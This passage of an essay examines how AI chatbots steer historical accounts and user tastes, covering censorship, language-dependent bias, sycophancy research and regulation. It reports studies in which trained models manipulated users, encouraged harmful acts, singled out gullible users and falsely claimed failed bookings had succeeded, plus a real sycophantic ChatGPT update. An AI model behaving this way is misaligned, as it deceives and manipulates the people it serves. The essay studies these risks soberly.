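DeepSeek's chatbot also declined to describe Setsuko's diary, but in that case it gave the true reason, that it had no information about such a source. Censorship is easiest to count and notice when a chatbot refuses to answer. It would be much harder to spot in a smooth paragraph about "political disturbances" in 1989, followed by two on economic growth.

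### Who invented the radio

Some slants arise without anyone ordering them. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, five of them Chinese, five American and one European, about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages, and analysed 75,896 answers. When asked in Russian about the radio, the models named Alexander Popov in 85 per cent of answers, compared with 48 per cent in the other languages. The share of answers naming the printer Bi Sheng rose from 79 to 98 per cent when the questions were in Chinese, and the share naming the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont rose from 66 to 81 per cent when they were in Portuguese. The models named Isaac Newton and the Wright brothers in nearly every relevant answer, whatever the language.

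Asking a question in the language associated with an inventor multiplied the odds that the answer named him by 1.8, after adjustment for the length of the answers and several other factors. An inventor who would otherwise appear in half of the answers would then appear in about 64 per cent of them.

Most answers were fairly balanced. Only 4.6 per cent presented one name as settled fact, although for insulin it was 23.6 per cent, typically in favour of the Canadian Frederick Banting over the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. An answer can also name Popov without crediting him, and Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian reader may be well served by hearing about him. They are troubled that she cannot tell from the answer that it depends on the language she used.

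The companies that built these models may not have intended these differences, which could simply reflect what people write in each language. But governments influence that writing too. Guey and colleagues mention a Soviet campaign to establish Popov as the inventor of radio, which included an annual holiday. Soviet publicity may therefore still affect what chatbots answer in 2026. Such campaigns can't be the whole explanation, because inventors with no recorded commemoration also gained in their own languages, such as Choe Yun-ui, a Korean printer, who gained 11 percentage points. Language models rather than people coded the answers. The chatbots also nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of asking in Russian from the effect of answering in it.

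### Routes of control and how visible they are

These cases involve four ways someone can influence an AI account of history. The ways differ in how much a reader can notice on her own and in what she would need to make a comparison.

| Route | Example | What a reader can notice | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Popov in Russian answers | Nothing in the answer | The same question in another language or to another company's model |
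| Instructions | Grok in May and July 2025 | Nothing, unless the output is bizarre or the company publishes them | Another chatbot, or an older answer from the same one |
| Filters on the service | DeepSeek's error message | That an answer is missing | A downloaded copy of the model, or any uncensored source |
| Choice of sources | Grokipedia's citations | The links, if she opens them | Wikipedia's article on the same subject |

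Publishing a chatbot's instructions has limited value, because readers can't check whether the system is running the text the company shows them. In May 2025 xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt. According to the company, old instructions got back in that July through a different piece of code.

The visible incidents are also a biased sample. People noticed Grok's posts about Hitler within hours because they were grotesque. An instruction to give the grievances of strikers one paragraph instead of two would probably never have made the news. So the known scandals can't show how common steering is, and they may lead readers to expect that it will be obvious. (Open steering exists too. In July 2026, as Salon describes, Trump ordered signs outside the Smithsonian museums that warn visitors of "inaccurate information" inside. Anyone who objects to such a sign knows what it says and who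 ordered it.)

Comparing sources works only if they are independent of each other. Someone who checks the power station's history in Grokipedia against Wikipedia will find they agree, because one copied the other. If she asks ChatGPT and it cites Grokipedia, she still doesn't have an independent source. An original document such as the trial file in the Schlick case can mislead her too, but it doesn't change when a company edits a prompt.

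Readers also need access to other accounts to compare them. China has blocked Wikipedia in every language since 2019, so a reader in Chengdu who gets an apology instead of an answer from DeepSeek would need special software to check Wikipedia, and using it might be risky.

### From a steered account to a changed mind

This evidence shows that xAI's changes altered Grok's answers, that Grokipedia leans differently from Wikipedia, and that DeepSeek's models avoid certain events, but none of the studies measured readers' beliefs before and after they read the texts. The million views of the French post about Auschwitz are the number of times X displayed it, and some of the people who saw it presumably shared it in disgust.

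It is uncertain even how many people read Grokipedia. Its counter shows over 83 million views for its article on Barack Obama, but DiResta and Robertson also cite an outside estimate of 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026. Unless traffic had fallen sharply since the launch, automated programs probably account for many of the article's views.

In the experiment with the Seattle summaries, slanted but accurate texts shifted readers' opinions by a fraction of a point, so slanted accounts plausibly change some readers' minds. But Koch and Posztos measured slant on a classifier's scale, and nobody knows how large a shift on that scale it takes to change a reader's opinion. Blatant falsehoods may have a different effect, since a post that praises Hitler could make people trust the chatbot less.

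There is even less evidence about preferences. Someone who reads Grokipedia because she thinks Wikipedia is too liberal has chosen it over a free alternative, and Musk has been very open about his aims. She might well stand by that choice after reading every study of Grokipedia's sources. If so, her preference is not manipulated, even if the encyclopedia is worse. The reader in Chengdu is closer to Elster's fox. If she comes to feel that 1989 is not worth asking about, her lack of interest can't justify the filter that helped to produce it.

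A third reader asks ChatGPT about a politician and gets a sentence that came from Grokipedia, Musk's encyclopedia, which she didn't choose and may dislike. If she likes the answer and comes back, her clicks will count as a preference for ChatGPT, and she won't know the sentence came from Grokipedia unless she opens the link.

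## Systems trained on their users' approval

A reader who keeps using ChatGPT because she likes its answers also gives OpenAI information it can use to build the next version. Musk and the Chinese government had their own aims for the chatbots they influenced, but training on approval can change people's tastes even if everyone at the company only wants to please its users.

### From a thumbs-up to the next model

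OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. After a model has learned from text and from examples of good answers, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training process scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

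OpenAI considers users' approval again before it releases a new version. It gives the version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use it.

Suppose a woman asks an AI whether people in her home town resisted the Nazis. The AI could link to the town council's minutes, which are dull and suggest that hardly anyone did. Or it could praise her question and say that many ordinary townspeople showed quiet courage. If users tend to give the second kind of answer a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will make it more common, even if nobody at the company intends to favor that account of the town. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate.

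In this case the readers' taste stays the same and the model adapts to it. The taste may also adapt to the model.

### When answers change the taste that scores them

Most methods for training AI on human preferences treat those preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens without that assumption. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that a given action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. They add *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of *θ* has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change *θ* as well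 as the world.

If the person scores every step *t* as she is at that moment, the system's total (leaving out the state of the world) is

*R*(*θ*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₂, *a*₂) + *R*(*θ*₃, *a*₃) + …

where *a* is the action and *R* the score. There are two ways to raise this total. The system can give people what they want, or it can change *θ* so that they want what it gives them.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. The scores cancel out over two steps, but from three steps onwards the system gets a higher total by converting him than by leaving him alone.

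A milder version of this could happen to a reader of history. In a made-up example, a reader who likes original documents gives 6 approval points to every answer that leads her to some. She gives the first flattering summary 4, but it changes her taste, and she gives each later summary 9. Over ten sessions, answers that lead to documents earn 60 points, while summaries earn 4 + 9 × 9 = 85. By her original taste, those ten summaries would earn only 40.

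A system judged on one session picks documents, which score 6 points to 4 for summaries, but a system judged on two sessions picks summaries, by 13 to 12. The summaries' lead grows by three points with each further session. The result also depends on which of the user's tastes is used for scoring.

| Who scores the answers | Documents | Summaries | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader as she is at each of ten sessions | 60 | 85 | Summaries |
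| The reader as she is at the end, for all ten | 60 | 90 | Summaries |
| The reader as she was at the start, for all ten | 60 | 40 | Documents |
| The reader as she was at the start, for one session | 6 | 4 | Documents |

Scoring by her final taste favours the summaries most, because by then she thinks even the first one was worth 9. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training on human ratings resembles this rule, since people rate an answer only after it has affected them. Scoring by her original taste would protect the documents, but it would also preserve a poor taste. An assistant scored by the taste of a girl who finds old letters boring at 15 would have no reason to show her one at 30.

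Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. One scores answers by the tastes a person would have developed without the system, another forbids the system to change those tastes at all, and a third has somebody decide which taste is right. They also propose a rule under which the outcome must be at least as good as if the system had done nothing, judged by every taste the person could come to have. Whether the summaries pass this rule depends on what the reader would have done without the assistant. If she would have read documents, the summaries fail, because they score 40 by her original taste and the documents score 60. If she would have read nothing, the summaries pass. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either allow unwanted influence or are so cautious that the system may hardly be able to act.

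With different numbers in the example, judging a system on two sessions would be safer than judging it on one. Suppose the reader gives the first flattering summary 8, then sees through the flattery and gives later ones 3. A system judged on one session now picks the summary, by 8 to 6, and a system judged on two picks documents, by 12 to 11. Carroll and colleagues describe clickbait similarly, as raising engagement at first and reducing trust later. They mention that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored judging its recommendations over longer periods. Which period is better for readers of history therefore depends on whether they tire of flattery or come to like it.

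A model doesn't have to plan ahead to reach the 85 points. If a company tests two versions for a month and keeps the one people use more, it is judging them on many sessions, even if each version was trained to write one good answer at a time.

### A chatbot that lied about bookings

Soon afterwards, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns from ratings that reward bad behaviour (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other copies of the model or by GPT-4o-mini. After each round, they collected ratings of the new version and trained it again.

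They used four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it higher if it encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. In the third, users asked for advice about a risky step, such as trying smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

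The fourth setting was a booking service whose software always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors but couldn't see what the software was doing. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

An assistant for historical research could have a similar problem. A reader usually can't see which archives it has searched, and she may give a poor rating to an answer that admits it found nothing. Training on her ratings could favour false claims of a thorough search. It could also favour replies that discourage her from reading the original documents, such as a remark that the file is in difficult handwriting and wouldn't add much. Elster's fox made up his own reasons for not wanting the grapes, whereas this reader would get hers from the assistant. Nobody has tested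 an archive assistant for this.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users easy to win over with harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. The team tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out the worst conversations. Both helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

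The experiment showed a risk of the training method, but it provides little evidence about how chatbots behave today. The ratings came from simulated users, and the researchers accept that real users would often respond differently. They also had a language model write background details that implied which users were gullible, which may have made those users easier to identify than gullible people are in reality. The advice setting is the most similar to the case of a reader whose taste changes, because users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation, but the researchers call that setup unrealistic.

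### The update OpenAI withdrew

A milder case affected ChatGPT's real users about five months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Because the changes were made together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The model in the therapy experiment singled out vulnerable people, but OpenAI doesn't report that its own model did.

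OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI later said that going with the users was "the wrong call". Users' approval had helped to train the model, and OpenAI then relied on approval again to check the result. A check of that kind is bound to be poor at catching a model that is too eager to please.

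OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, but if they grow to like it, as the reader in the example did, measuring long-term satisfaction would favour the summaries even more.

### Whether people come back for flattery

People seem to like chatbots that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of a set of Reddit posts where other people on the site had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

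Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot, which either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour over eight exchanges. Across the experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the live chats, people whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour were also 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions, and trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more. They were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

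These figures probably overstate the appeal of flattery, because the study compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what people had done. Some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They also measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version and let people choose. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, all unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, a small majority (54.6 per cent) picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended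 to explain that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

More flattery doesn't always earn more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three versions instructed to judge claims on their merits, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with the AI. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version that judged claims on their merits less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version higher than the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers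 could easily have missed a small difference.

Naveed and Fain also tested how accurate each version remained when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The version that judged claims on their merits was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary model 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent. These figures come from a separate set of questions, so participants hadn't necessarily seen those mistakes. A company that trained only on the participants' ratings would have had a reason to avoid the most accurate version but no clear reason to avoid the least accurate. Yet in an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI.

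None of these conversations was about history. Someone defending their own behaviour in a quarrel has more reason to want agreement than someone asking when a treaty was signed. Someone asking what their family, town or country did in a war probably has more reason than the second but less than the first. Naveed and Fain's participants also changed their minds about as often with each version of the chatbot, so people who are pleased with a chatbot don't necessarily believe it.

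### Three weeks of agreement

People who rate flattery highly may have liked it all along, so researchers have to follow the same people over time to see whether a taste changes. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had none. Each week, those with a chatbot reported how inclined they were to turn to it for advice, and how inclined they were to turn to friends and family.

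People generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one, a small effect (d = 0.19). Those with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

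In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18). Like friends, original documents can take more effort than a chatbot and don't always offer what people hope for. A trial file might likewise seem more laborious after a year of chatbot summaries that fit what the reader already thought, but no known study has tested this.

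Even the three-week study doesn't clearly show that people's tastes changed. The difference appeared early and then persisted, so people may just have found the sycophantic chatbot more pleasant from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't directly compare participants' later answers with those from before the study, because the first survey asked about AI chatbots in general rather than the one each person later used.

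People felt better understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. This is the best hint of an acquired taste. The increase was steeper with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, but it was small, and far below the jump from 4 points to 9 in the example. Other ratings, such as how good people felt after a conversation, stayed level or fell slightly. Over three weeks, then, people didn't tire much of flattery or develop a strong craving for it. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open what would happen over months or years.

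### Teachers change tastes too

A reader who likes original documents probably learned to like them from a teacher, or from a historian whose books made archives sound exciting. Since other people had already influenced her taste, it isn't obvious why anyone should protect it from a chatbot's influence.

Reversing the example makes this harder to answer. A pupil likes summaries and gives them 6 points each. Her teacher makes her read old letters instead. She gives the first letter 4 points, but comes to like them and gives every later one 9. After ten lessons the letters have earned 85 points. Summaries would have earned 60, and by her original taste the letters are worth only 40. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would call this a good education. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that Bob's story can be rewritten to make the influence seem desirable without changing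 the mathematics. They also note that influence may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapist.

So there is no preference free of influence to go back to, and we can't tell a teacher from a flatterer by the scores alone. Anyone defending the teacher has to point to something else, such as her openness about what she is doing, the pupil's freedom to return to summaries, or the pupil's later gratitude.

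Just as a teacher can tell her class that she wants them to enjoy reading letters, a company could tell readers that it trains its assistant on their ratings and that flattering answers get higher ratings. If knowing this kept the reader's taste from changing, every summary would stay at 4 points, and the documents would win by 60 to 40. If it made no difference, the summaries would still earn 85 points.

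The evidence is mixed on whether people recognise flattery from chatbots. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the *Science* article, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. But participants in the article's experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three other experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People may know that chatbots flatter users in general and still not notice when it happens to them.

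In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that an answer came from an AI didn't reduce its influence, as with the AI-written policy messages, but the label didn't mention the flattery. An earlier version of the article, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy, just as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. After the live chats, the researchers told participants whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree with them. They could easily have tested the idea by asking for a second rating at that point.

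Whether the reader could go back depends on how she would now rate an answer that leads to documents, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose she would give it 3 points at first and 6 again after a few sessions. Her old taste would then be easy to recover, but a system that compares only the scores for its next answer would have no reason to offer her documents at 3 points when a summary earns 9, so the change could last for years despite being reversible. In the Google experiment, people went back to opening websites once the AI Overviews disappeared, which suggests that some reading habits recover quickly when the page changes. But some good influences can't be reversed, such as teaching children to read.

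If an influence changes what a person approves of, her approval afterwards is weak evidence that it was good for her. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling content about it, though she would have been horrified to hear this at the start. But a person's original tastes can't be allowed to rule out every change either, because then the pupil would never get past her first letter.

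The test for Marta, the reader in Graz, works better, because it gives her the facts and the file before asking whether she endorses her preference. For the reader in the example, the test would also have to include a summary of the same subject without the flattery. If she rates that summary at only 4 points, she had been rating the flattery. The same test works on the teacher. If the pupil stops reading letters as soon as nobody praises her for it, she had come to like the praise rather than the letters.

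## Measures to keep documents in reach and limit manipulation

Marta can spend an afternoon with the trial file only if somebody has kept it and lets her see it. Many documents of recent history are web pages, which disappear quickly. SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* cites a Pew study which found that 38 per cent of the web pages online in 2013 were gone a decade later. The best-known defence against that loss is the Wayback Machine, a collection of more than a trillion saved pages. The Internet Archive, an American non-profit library, has been building it since 1996. News publishers have begun to block the Wayback Machine because of AI.

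### Newspapers that block the Internet Archive

A website can ask automated programs called crawlers to stay away by naming them in a public file, robots.txt. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, used a database of these files for 1,167 news sites and found that 241 asked at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers to stay away. About 80 per cent of those sites belonged to one company, USA Today Co. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) gives the latest known count, from May, of 382 sites, including 342 local outlets.

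The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the second count covered extra sites and one more crawler. Some of the blocks also have no effect. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that 23 major publications are blocking "ia_archiverbot", but Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that it doesn't use that crawler. The figures are therefore a better measure of how many publishers want to keep the Archive out than of how many have succeeded.

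The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive without paying. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at *The Guardian*, as saying that AI businesses want "readily available, structured databases of content". *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, has gone beyond robots.txt and imposed what Graham calls a hard block.

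No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company has done this. That offers limited reassurance, because newspapers can't see copying that takes place on the Archive's computers. Graham replies in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the concerns are "understandable, but unfounded", because the Archive limits download speeds, filters traffic and watches for new kinds of scraping. He admits these defences could be better. The digital rights group EFF argues that, whatever the courts decide about AI training, publishers are punishing a library for a dispute it didn't start.

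Subscribers can still read old articles on the *Times* website, but the block deprives the public of dated copies that the publisher doesn't control. Without such copies, nobody outside the newspaper can easily show that an article has changed since publication, and if a local paper closes its site, there may be no copy at all. AI accounts need independent, dated copies too. DiResta and Robertson used archived copies to show that Grokipedia's articles had stopped changing.

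*The Baltimore Banner* blocks the Archive but admits the crawlers of ChatGPT and Claude, because it wants chatbots to link to its own site rather than to a copy. This is sensible for the newspaper, but in thirty years a historian of Baltimore might find that AI systems had processed the *Banner*'s reporting and the Archive had not saved it.

A pledge of 30 October 2026 may ease the dispute. The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic will honour a standard instruction not to train on a site's content. Microsoft will start in February 2027 and Google sometime that year. If the companies also applied a site's instruction to the Archive's copies of its pages, publishers would have less reason to block the Archive. However, the instruction covers only future training and doesn't stop crawlers from collecting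 pages for other purposes. Microsoft and Google also warn that sites using it may appear less often in AI answers.

### Withdrawing pages from AI answers

On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let websites keep their content out of its AI features and still appear in ordinary search results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers training, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and grounding (Google's term for retrieval). Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary results for opting out, in Britain or elsewhere. Most of the order took effect on 3 December, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let sites withdraw individual pages from grounding in search.

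Google opened its opt-out control to sites worldwide on 31 August, although the order concerns only answers shown to people in the United Kingdom. But publishers have hardly used it, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. One switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the summaries in Discover, Google's news feed, so a publisher can't leave one and stay in the others. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* adds that a site that opts out might also lose its place in Top Stories, the row of trending news.

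Publishers had also been waiting to learn how many visits Google's AI features send them, and Google began to release those numbers just before the December deadline. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports Google's claim that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click rate there than from search overall. This is consistent with Agarwal and Sen's experiment, because a link in an Overview can draw many clicks even if the Overview prevents more visits than it sends. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate of the clicks that one site gave up when it opted out as a test, along with a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings. These results come from a single site, so they aren't a reliable guide to what other sites would see.

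The opt-out helps publishers more than readers. If a newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the Overview from the remaining sites, and readers won't see that a source is missing. The extension in the Google experiment removed the whole Overview, so the extra visits it produced don't show what would happen if one source withdrew. If careful publishers withdraw first, AI accounts could get worse and stay just as popular.

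The order may be more useful to archives. The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, which would include a national library. Once publishers can control use page by page, a library could let Google use its catalogue, which helps people find a diary, but withhold the transcription, so that anyone who wants to read it has to visit. People who would never have visited, however, would learn nothing from the diary.

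Some publishers have a reason to stay in AI answers besides visits to their sites. An unnamed executive told Digiday that they sell brands influence over the wording of AI answers, because a mention in the answer is worth more to a brand than a link. This is one person's description of an advertising business, but a government could try the same method to get a more favorable account of an old war, and readers would see only the resulting answer.

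### Links to the exact passage

The order also protects readers more directly by requiring Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in its AI answers, and to give people "a clear means to access" it. Publishers asked for more, such as a minimum standard or a duty to make sources prominent. Google objected that a broad duty could force it to list dozens of irrelevant sources, and the CMA agreed that it is hard to establish which pages contributed to an answer. Whether a small grey icon would satisfy the order depends on what the CMA considers clear. The CMA also dropped a proposal that Google publish figures on the accuracy of its answers, partly because rivals wouldn't have to do so, but Google must still explain how it measures accuracy.

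A stricter rule would require each claim to link to the passage that supports it. This is easy for an ordinary web page, because a link can include the first words of a sentence, and the browser will scroll to that sentence and highlight it. For a scan, text-recognition software can record each word's position on the page, and the link can open the image at that spot. This method fails where the software misread the line, which is more likely with handwriting.

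A link to the exact passage behind an AI answer lets readers see in seconds when the answer goes further than its source, without searching a forty-page file. The link doesn't help with omissions, because it can't point to a passage the answer left out. It can also make a document look simpler than it is. A reader who lands on Ole Hanson's sentence about an attempted revolution in Seattle may not scroll up to learn that Hanson, the mayor, was defending his own conduct.

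The larger problem, as Pew's count showed, is that people rarely follow links. A better design might print a few lines of the original beside the answer, so people could read them without clicking. For example, any summary of Setsuko's diary would appear next to her vow to be as strong as the women of Saipan. The passages would take up space, particularly on a phone, and some documents would need translation or the rights holder's permission. There is no known published trial comparing this design with an ordinary list of links.

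### A switch for AI summaries

Letting people turn off the summaries addresses a different problem, which is that someone may read an AI account only because it comes first. In 2024 Google introduced a Web filter that shows only links, but people have to select it after each search. The search engine DuckDuckGo has a setting that keeps summaries off.

People who used such a switch would probably open more websites, but few people change a default. Agarwal and Sen's extension led to a website visit in about 19 more of every 100 searches with an Overview. If one person in twenty turned Overviews off, and those people searched like everyone else, the gain across all users would be about one visit per 100 such searches. The gain could be smaller, because people who look for the switch may already scroll past the summary.

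A company could instead ask every user once, with two buttons of the same size, whether to show the summary or the sources first. This would be close to the fair baseline needed to test for manipulation. The company would have to make the choice easy to change, since a beginner who has never opened a court file can't yet know which she prefers. Google would also have a commercial reason to word the question in its own favor.

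### Labels

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies heavily on telling people when they are dealing with AI. Under Article 50, a company must design a chatbot so that people know it is not a person, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the original timetable, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but later amendments gave systems already on the market some extra months to add the marks.

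These duties address deception about who wrote a text. In the experiments with historical summaries and policy messages, AI labels made no clear difference. Marta already knows that her assistant is an AI, so she would learn nothing from a label. The machine-readable marks may do more good by helping archivists separate genuine letters from generated ones, though a mark in text is easily lost when someone rewrites or retypes the text.

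The exception for edited text is reasonable, since a newspaper that checks an article should be as responsible for it as for any other article. But the exception could also let an AI account of the Seattle strike reach readers without a label after an editor had confirmed every date and missed the slant. A label that described the evidence might be more useful than one that named the author. A reader would know what she was missing if the label read "Based on two encyclopedia articles and no documents from 1919." But software would have to classify the sources correctly, and a Grokipedia footnote that leads to a chatbot conversation shows how easily it could misclassify one.

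### Whether a slow change of taste could break EU law

Article 5 of the same act bans some kinds of manipulation. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A case must meet several conditions to fall under the ban.

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
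2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

If somebody brought a case about the grey icon, the company's lawyers would first argue that the icon is ordinary page design, not a technique of the AI system. The act's preamble supports their case, since it states that lawful and common commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves. The first condition would be much easier to meet if the assistant had instead falsely told Marta that the file was illegible.

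The next two conditions depend on what would have happened otherwise. The evidence for Marta alone is weak, but the ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour, and the company's own trial of the two layouts would be strong evidence of that. Someone would still have to show that hiding a link impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, rather than just making one option less convenient.

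The case would most likely fail on the requirement to show harm. The preamble mentions physical and psychological health and financial interests in particular. It also includes harm that builds up over time, so a change isn't excluded for taking years. But a woman who no longer wants to read court files has suffered nothing like an illness or a financial loss. The outcome could be different if a family asked an assistant about property the Nazis had taken from them, and it discouraged them from looking at the file until the deadline for a claim had passed. A system that consistently led people to doubt a genocide might harm a group, although a court would have to decide how direct that harm was.

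Marta's preference could therefore fail all three tests for manipulation and still have a legal origin. Parliament and governments could close that gap by lowering the threshold of harm, but officials would then have to decide what people ought to like reading. A ministry could use that power against a critical archive as easily as against a flattering chatbot. No known decision has applied the ban to reading habits, so there is no evidence yet that it deters anyone from shaping them.

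### Rules that developers write for their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It says that selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints can be forms of steering, so the rule as written covers an account that is accurate but slanted. The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter users.

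Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models prohibits influence that exploits people's psychological weaknesses or bypasses their reason. It treats influence that the model would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. One consideration for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to an endorsed preference. The model can therefore just give a date to someone doing a crossword, but it should help a student who wants to learn to read sources with reading them.

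Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's rules already warned against flattery when the company released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Such rules also apply only to what a model writes. Page designers chose Marta's icon, and no rule about the model's behaviour would have stopped them.

Outsiders can check part of this. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery in 11 models without needing the companies' permission. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. That risk concerns large populations and people who make important decisions, so the companies are unlikely to check whether a retired teacher is losing interest in files. There is no known regular independent audit that tests either company's models against that company's rules on steering and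 reliance. Such an audit would also need records of how the same people use an assistant over months, which raises privacy objections.

### Comparing an account with its document in class

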